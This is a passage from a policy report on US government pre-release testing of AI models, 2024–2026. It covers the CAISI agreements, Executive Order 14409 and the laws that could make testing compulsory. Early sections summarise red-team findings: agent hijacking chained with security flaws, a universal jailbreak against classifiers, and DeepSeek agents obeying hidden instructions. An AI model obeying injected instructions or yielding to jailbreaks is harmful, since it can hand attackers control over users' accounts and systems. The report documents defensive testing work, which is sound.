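The 2024 exercises tested a model at a single point in time. By 2025, government testers were also repeatedly attacking the companies' defences while engineers repaired them. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI gave the US centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate software and websites for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's team used this access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown security flaws. It first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have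 let a sophisticated attacker control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This is probably the best public example of the agreements making a product safer, but the testers seem to have found the flaws after launch. Early access gave them a head start. If their work with the company had ended on release day, the flaws might have stayed in the product longer.

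Anthropic gave the US and UK governments early versions of its classifiers and had them attack these filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses the testers found, some before launch and some after. One was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. Instead of only blocking this method, Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness.

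The testers needed unusual help from the companies to do this. Anthropic supplied versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on the design of its defences and its classifiers' scores for each attempt. The two sides were in contact every day at critical times. OpenAI gave the UK institute comparable access for work on biological misuse and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The UK team filed more than a dozen detailed reports and judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access, so the number of reports overstates how exposed the product was to ordinary criminals.

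Both companies had an interest in making the partnerships look good, and each chose which flaws to describe. Their accounts have some credibility because they admit specific failures. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credited the centre's work with concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Anthropic usually reported the American and British findings together, which makes it hard to tell how much the US testers contributed.

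### Why the agreements outlasted the order

This work continued even though Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST (NIST slides, 2025). The department's new list of tasks for CAISI included voluntary agreements with developers (reproduced by SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy).

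The agreements survived partly because they were memoranda between the institute and the two companies, so revoking the order did not cancel them. Trump could still have told the centre to stop testing, and either company could have stopped sending models. Neither side did, which suggests both were getting something they wanted.

The companies got skilled attackers who reported their findings privately, and whose colleagues in other agencies knew things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company could not easily learn. A developer that wants one national regime instead of many state ones also has good reason to cooperate with federal testing, because it supports the argument for federal regulation. In a statement on state and federal AI laws, OpenAI proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger CAISI, because no state could fully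 match its expertise and access.

The administration, for its part, could direct the centre towards its own priorities. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to help American developers against security threats and to evaluate Chinese models. Its current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The list also gives the centre the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. (The longer name is recent. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Trump told agencies in September 2026 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".)

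In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for an advocacy group, MacKenzie said the survival of the institute's core mission reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The group had reason to stress this support because it favoured the mission.

The agreements probably also lasted because they were weak. Companies had to provide some staff time and a few weeks' access to a model, but they never had to delay a launch. If officials had been able to hold back a product, the companies and a president opposed to heavy regulation would both have had a stronger motive to end the agreements.

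### Chinese models, tested without consent

CAISI could test the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models without an agreement because their weights are published, but it had to wait until DeepSeek released them.

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek had released the oldest of its three, R1, eight months earlier. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the hacking and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material given to agents. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same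 DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These last two results matter most to businesses that might build products on DeepSeek. The refusal rate is a weaker guide to what determined criminals could do, because they can retrain a model with published weights until it stops refusing.

CAISI worked faster on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released for anyone to download on 6 November 2025. CAISI evaluated the model the same month, but NIST did not publish *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* until 12 December, five weeks after the release. Kimi scored 40 per cent on a public set of hacking challenges, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent.

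In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains the estimate, which borrows a method from the scoring of school examinations. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a gap of 460 points:

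3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50 per cent chance of solving.

The size of the lag depends on which tests are used. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was roughly level with American models only two months old. On public mathematics tests the leading models were nearly equal, with V4 scoring 97 per cent on one of them and GPT-5.5 scoring 100. The gap was wider on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a set of hard hacking challenges on which GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and V4 an estimated 32. CAISI's estimate is the more convincing of the two, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of the questions were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them.

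CAISI's comparisons call for some caution, because an office that must show American leadership has an incentive to choose flattering ones. Lutnick used the 2025 results to announce that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also published less welcome findings, including that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI could publish all this without harming a partner. Its work on unreleased American models involves trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, and the developers can end their cooperation. As a result, the public had more government data on some Chinese models than on the newest American ones. By late June 2026 there were reports, cited in a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

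### The agreements of 5 May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST wrote that they built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, identified the earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not describe the renegotiated terms.

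According to NIST, the agreements help officials understand what AI can do and where international competition stands, and they encourage "voluntary product improvements". A company that receives a bad result can therefore decide whether to fix the problem. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards, but NIST did not mention any requirement to do so.

The agreements also allow for testing in classified environments. Some of the most useful test questions would reveal what the government knows about weapons or foreign hackers, so officials cannot type them into a company's ordinary service. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models would undergo classified testing, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support it. CAISI's task list puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may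 have to lead the classified ones.

Those agencies could already contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes to give regular feedback. Evaluators from other agencies may also join the tests. In the o1 exercise, specialists from the NSA, the signals-intelligence agency, and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology part.

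NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased and others on models already released. NIST did not name the models or say how long testers had with each, how many models had their safeguards removed, or what the companies changed as a result. The average of about two evaluations a month since August 2024 shows that testing had become routine, but without those details it is hard to judge how thorough it was.

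CAISI has a small staff for its workload. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, called it "tiny" and noted that it had no permanent leader, although it had appointed a new director, Chris Fall, shortly before the May agreements. With five developers under agreement and Chinese releases to track, CAISI has to choose which models to examine closely.

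Money also limits how thorough each test can be. In 2024 the two institutes spent far less on running the models than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, so they warned that their results might understate what the models could do. CAISI still capped the computing budget for each task in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation. Equal caps make a comparison fairer, but an attacker with more money can run a model for longer than the cap allows.

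By then, the White House had begun to help run the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, dates the change to about April 2026. Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage CAISI jointly: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

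## From Mythos to the order signed on 2 June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not yet release the model to the public. The company judged it so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that software makers needed time to repair their products first. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). By early June they had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

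Eight weeks after the announcement Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, signed one of his own.

### How dangerous Mythos was

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

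The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached the cap, so it might have done better with a higher one.

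The institute later received a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but completing "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, is better evidence of a real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos, with three completions of "The Last Ones". A government that tested only one version of one company's model would therefore have had incomplete information about AI capabilities within weeks.

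These results come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute measures or estimates how long hacking tasks take human experts, then works out how long a task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. They did so well on the longest tasks that the institute could no longer measure their limits precisely.

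*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence nine days after Trump signed the order. It combined about fifteen sets of tests and put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit flaws rather than find them, and the evidence on finding them was less clear. Reports of serious flaws among 21 notable organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

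Officials did not have Epoch's analysis in April, but its conclusion broadly supports their alarm. Software makers would have to fix flaws much faster if everyone could use a model this good at exploiting them.

### From drug approval to a voluntary draft

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The White House also blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn called this an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and noted that officials had not scrutinised OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 in the same way.

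The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings on the new models, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites one source who said work on the plan had begun before Mythos was released, so the model was not the only reason for it. The plan covered only AI used by governments, so it was narrower than the eventual order, which covered models that companies release to the public.

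On 6 May, the day after CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested something much stricter. He told Fox Business that the White House was studying a possible order under which risky models would reach the public only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). He was describing preclearance, since the Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

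Participation was voluntary under the draft order. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text, which would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported voluntary vetting. Others in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

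Agencies also disagreed about who should run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead it had through CAISI, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that a technology industry source asked why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws. The drafters put off the harder problem of what to do if the tests showed that a model was dangerous. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported this gap the day before the planned signing.

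Some of Trump's own supporters wanted him to go further. Steve Bannon, a former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter urging Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79 per cent favoured government testing before release and 87 per cent favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so readers should treat its figures with some caution, but they help explain why a president who disliked regulation was considering an order.

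### The signing that Trump cancelled

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, without saying which. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

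The press soon attributed the decision to phone calls from three men. The most detailed account concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. Cai and colleagues relied on a senior White House official and two other people, all unnamed. According to the official, Sacks had joined a review of the order that week, and the White House expected his support. On Wednesday night he began to raise concerns, and on Thursday morning he called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the signing. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment and had neither confirmed nor denied the widely reported call.

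Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, spoke to Trump before or after he decided not to sign. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded him not to. Axios also reported that all three had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor reported that they had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk called the Post's account false and wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported both denials. The timing is hard to settle because the reports rest on unnamed sources and the denials come from interested parties.

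Politico reported that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony at such short notice, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send more junior people. Four people familiar with the planning thought this was part of the reason for the delay.

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, helped revive the order within days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told administration officials that their models would keep getting more powerful and that officials could not put off a policy forever. They worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved a 30-day version that night and signed it the next day without a public ceremony.

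*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the signed order and the May draft. These were the cut from 90 days to 30 and the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

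### What the order tells agencies to do

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computers. Section 2 directs agencies to protect their own systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also gives the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

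Section 3 covers testing before release. The Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. They had to consult several others, including Commerce through NIST. Trump did not mention CAISI in the order, although it already had testing agreements with five developers.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to create a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model. The scope is much narrower than in Biden's order, which also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may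 not learn how far its model was from the threshold.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. It is slightly unclear whether this means judging a particular model or setting the threshold, because the preceding sentence in the order is about the threshold. According to an account of the draft that officials shared with companies in May, the NSA would have the final say on which systems were covered, and most commentators read the signed order the same way. Trump set no deadline for the NSA to decide on a model.

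Sacks described a stricter threshold than the order's text contains. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models that represent a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not small updates to existing models. But Section 3(a) refers to a threshold of ability, and a small update to a model already above that threshold would normally be above it too. The NSA could adopt Sacks's interpretation, but the order does not require it to.

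Section 3(b) directs the agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered. If the model was covered, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets and rules against leaks. The order sets no minimum, so two days of access would also fit the text. It also doesn't define access, so a company could offer the finished product with its filters on.

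Developers could also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The clause gives neither side a veto and provides no way to settle disagreements. Early access is valuable because a bank that has a model like Mythos can repair its systems before criminals have anything similar. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft overall, warned that the government's role in choosing partners would let officials pick winners and losers. The White House's fact sheet for the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeated Wiles's assurance that the administration was not picking winners and losers.

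Anthropic and the government were already choosing partners together in some form. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It said this followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

### When the 30 days begin

Under the text that the White House issued, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner and gets access first. The remaining partners follow, and the public may have to wait much longer. Many reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), The Philadelphia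 Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) and WIRED's coverage.

The table shows when government access would begin under each proposed maximum if a company planned to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October. It also shows when government access to Mythos, which reached its partners on 7 April, would have begun if the order had existed then.

| Maximum period | Partner release on 1 October | Mythos, partner release on 7 April |
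|---|---|---|
| 14 days (sought by some in industry) | 17 September | 24 March |
| 30 days (signed order) | 1 September | 8 March |
| 90 days (May draft) | 3 July | 7 January |

If the company then limited the model to its partners for two months, the public would get it on 1 December, three months after the government first got access. Officials might keep their access during the partner stage, but the order does not provide for it. Counting back 30 days from the public release would wrongly put the start of government testing on 1 November, a month after the partners received the model.

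The company would also have to find out in advance whether its model was covered. If the NSA needed three weeks to decide, a developer that wanted to offer the full 30 days would have to submit the model by 11 August. Some models will not have a partner stage. Lawyers at Jones Walker point out in *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) that the order does not define "trusted partners", which leaves the developer with substantial control over when the period starts, or whether it ever does.

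The cut to 30 days makes a large difference to the cost of taking part. A rough calculation uses the British institute's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or about 143 days:

growth during 90 days: 2^(90 ÷ 143) ≈ 1.55

growth during 30 days: 2^(30 ÷ 143) ≈ 1.16

On that trend, the best models would handle tasks about 55 per cent longer by the end of a 90-day wait, but only 16 per cent longer after 30 days. The estimate comes from a narrow set of tasks and doesn't measure sales, but it shows why a company might fear falling behind during a three-month review. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. This is plausible for a company that already spends a month testing a finished model, since the government could run its tests at the same time. It would be less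 true for a company that wanted to give the model to partners as soon as training ended.

Who gets access first could also affect other testers. Before the May signing, an industry source told Axios it was unclear whether a company giving a model to the US government could share it with allied countries for their safety tests during the same period. The signed text does not resolve this. If Britain's institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it might have to wait until the American period is over.

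### What section 3(c) leaves open

Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" shall be construed to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause reads as a promise that the government will not license AI, and Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime. The official fact sheet's summary of the clause left out the words "in this section", which makes the disclaimer sound broader than it is.

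Section 3(c) is a rule for interpreting section 3. Under it, if a company refused to submit a model, an official could not cite the voluntary framework as authority to order a delay in the launch. Section 3(c) would not apply if the official cited an export-control statute instead, and section 5 preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. The order neither creates nor removes a power to compel testing, and whether any existing statute provides one is a separate legal question. Even the limited promise in section 3(c) is hard to enforce, since the order gives developers no right to sue over it and a later order could remove it.

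The clause against mandatory licensing also does not explain why Trump changed his mind between May and June, because the draft he refused to sign already contained it word for word. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for such language, but they may have done so before that draft. The shorter period is therefore the only visible concession on testing.

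### First reactions

Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and offered to help carry it out. BGR thought a voluntary framework was "a workable starting point", even if some people disliked the 30-day period. Loring and colleagues saw good commercial reasons for Anthropic's support. The framework contained no penalties and was largely similar to what the company was already doing through Project Glasswing.

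This was also the main complaint of people who wanted a binding rule. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Loring and colleagues expected the framework to attract developers that already test their models carefully and to miss those that compete on speed. Where the framework worked, it would largely duplicate tests that companies were already running. That seems too pessimistic about what government testers can add, since CAISI and its British counterpart had found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, but the point about who volunteers is strong.

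Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the benchmark could be the basis of a mandatory system. (The article wrongly treats section 3(c) as an addition to the May draft.) It said hacking was unusually suitable for a legal threshold because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, which makes the results fairly objective. The British tests only partly support this claim. Testers can agree on whether a model took over a network, but a later version of Mythos succeeded more often, and the institute expected better results with more computing power. A binding rule would therefore have to specify the model version, tools and computing budget for the test. Otherwise, companies and officials could both run honest tests and reach opposite answers.

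Other critics thought the system would become compulsory in practice. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, welcomed the rejection of licensing but warned that a review based on classified benchmarks "can grow teeth later". Stout argued that officials might use the review to pressure developers over lawful content, and that large companies would find it easier to manage than small ones. Stout also doubted that a single release adds enough danger to justify a review, since models seem to get gradually better at finding flaws. Epoch's later analysis gives some support for gradual improvement in finding flaws, but much less for gradual improvement in exploiting them, where Mythos was a clear jump.

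Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, was harsher, describing the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around the order. Companies do face indirect pressure, but they would have faced it without an order too. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued after the cancelled signing that the alternative to an order was access through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. The reported block on wider access to Mythos was an example, since it came before any framework was published. The signed order put part of the relationship between government and developers in writing, although the threshold would be secret and developers had no set date for an answer.

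## Which laws could make testing compulsory

Order 14409 lets developers decline to submit their models. Trump could have made submission compulsory only if a statute gave him that power. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier reviewed the national security laws and found three candidates: the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). They thought none would reliably support a compulsory scheme. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues were more open to using parts of these laws for narrower purposes.

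Which laws would apply depends largely on whether officials want an account on an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards removed, or a delay to the launch while they study the results. A law that entitles them to an account may not let them delay the launch. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports from AI companies, covers requests for information, but Ball and Frazier doubted that any part of the Act extends to the model itself.

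### Priority contracts under the DPA

Title I of the DPA lets the president require companies to fill defence contracts before other customers' orders. BIS runs the system, in which a contract can be rated DO or DX. Both ratings take priority over unrated orders, and DX takes priority over DO. The government regularly uses this power for purchases, including software.

Title I also gives the president broader powers. He can "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company he finds capable of carrying it out, and he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

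To compel testing, a president could have the NSA draft a contract for 30 days' access to a named model before launch, then require the developer to accept it. The Act defines national defence broadly, so the link to defence would be fairly easy to show for a model like Mythos. Bullock and colleagues also cite guidance from the committee that coordinates use of the Act, which lists cyberattacks among the threats that Title I can address.

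A developer that refused such an order would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, expected a company in that position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. He wrote this in February, after Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions on military use.

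Rozenshtein's main legal question was whether the government can demand a product that a company does not already supply. Federal agencies have taken the view that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replied that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly. The regulations give companies some support by letting them reject a priority order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

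In Anthropic's case, the government could argue that it wanted the same model on different contractual terms. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thought that neither argument was certain to win, but that the allocation power's broad wording arguably favoured the government.

The same dispute would arise over testing. Customers cannot buy an unreleased model, and testers need a version without safeguards, which the company may never sell. However, several developers have already lent such versions to CAISI. The government could argue that these companies do supply them, so a developer's past cooperation might weaken its legal defence.

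If the company had to train a new version, its case would be stronger. Rozenshtein compared this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law on court orders, and a federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one of its requests because the FBI was seeking a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The DPA gives the government a stronger legal basis because it expressly authorises compulsion, and its definition of services includes developing critical technology. Even so, courts might hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

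Title I also has conditions that fit software poorly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A developer can give officials an account without taking the model away from anyone else, so it is hard to call the model scarce. It would also be awkward to claim that officials had no other way to get access while five developers had agreements to provide it.

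A president could instead try to control the computing power that developers need. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could, in theory, use Title I of the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its licensing conditions. It could also order other companies to put different work ahead of developing dangerous models. This would give officials influence over training as well as release, but Bullock and colleagues call it an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I. They write that no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the pandemic, the government used priority contracts to speed up production of masks and ventilators. A judge might be reluctant to treat a scheme for slowing production as a similar use of the law.

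### Production money, and the Act's expiry date

Under Title III of the DPA, the president can offer companies loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production that national defence requires. Bullock and colleagues point out that officials could attach conditions to these deals. For example, a company that wanted federal money for secure computing equipment might have to let CAISI test the models it trained there. The government could defend such a condition fairly easily in court because the company would have agreed to it, but the condition would not bind a developer that did not want the money.

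The money available in 2026 was also unlikely to change a large developer's plans. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act, and the Trump administration was using it for energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists awards and plans worth up to $592 million for a gas pipeline, power lines, coal plants and a coal export terminal. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for the 2027 financial year, but the request focuses on munitions, chemicals and critical materials.

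Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress keeps extending it for short periods. A defence bill in December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August, a draft stopgap spending law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed moving it to 11 December. Both chambers passed the stopgap law by wide margins, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The administration was still announcing new projects under the Act in October. The temporary provisions therefore appear to be in force in early December 2026 and due to expire within days unless Congress extends them again.

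Section 708, one of a few provisions that do not expire, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval. The agreements give members a defence against antitrust lawsuits, which might otherwise deter rival developers from agreeing on common tests or a slower pace of training. Bullock and colleagues thought this could produce an effective "pseudo-licensing" system without new legislation. It would still depend on companies choosing to join.

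Congress may also narrow Title I. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president who wanted to use Title I for testing would first have to declare an emergency. The bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

### Emergency powers over trade and communications

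IEEPA lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Declaring one would not be difficult, since presidents have done so dozens of times. Biden based his proposed rules for cloud providers on an emergency over foreign hacking that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. A president could argue that foreign attackers would use powerful AI models for hacking too.

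The Act gives no clear power over an American company that offers its model only to Americans. But the large developers sell worldwide, so Bullock and colleagues suggest requiring American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to pass one before selling them in the United States. An American company that wanted to launch everywhere on the same day would then have to pass the evaluation before launching at all. It could launch at home first without the evaluation, provided it could keep foreign users out.

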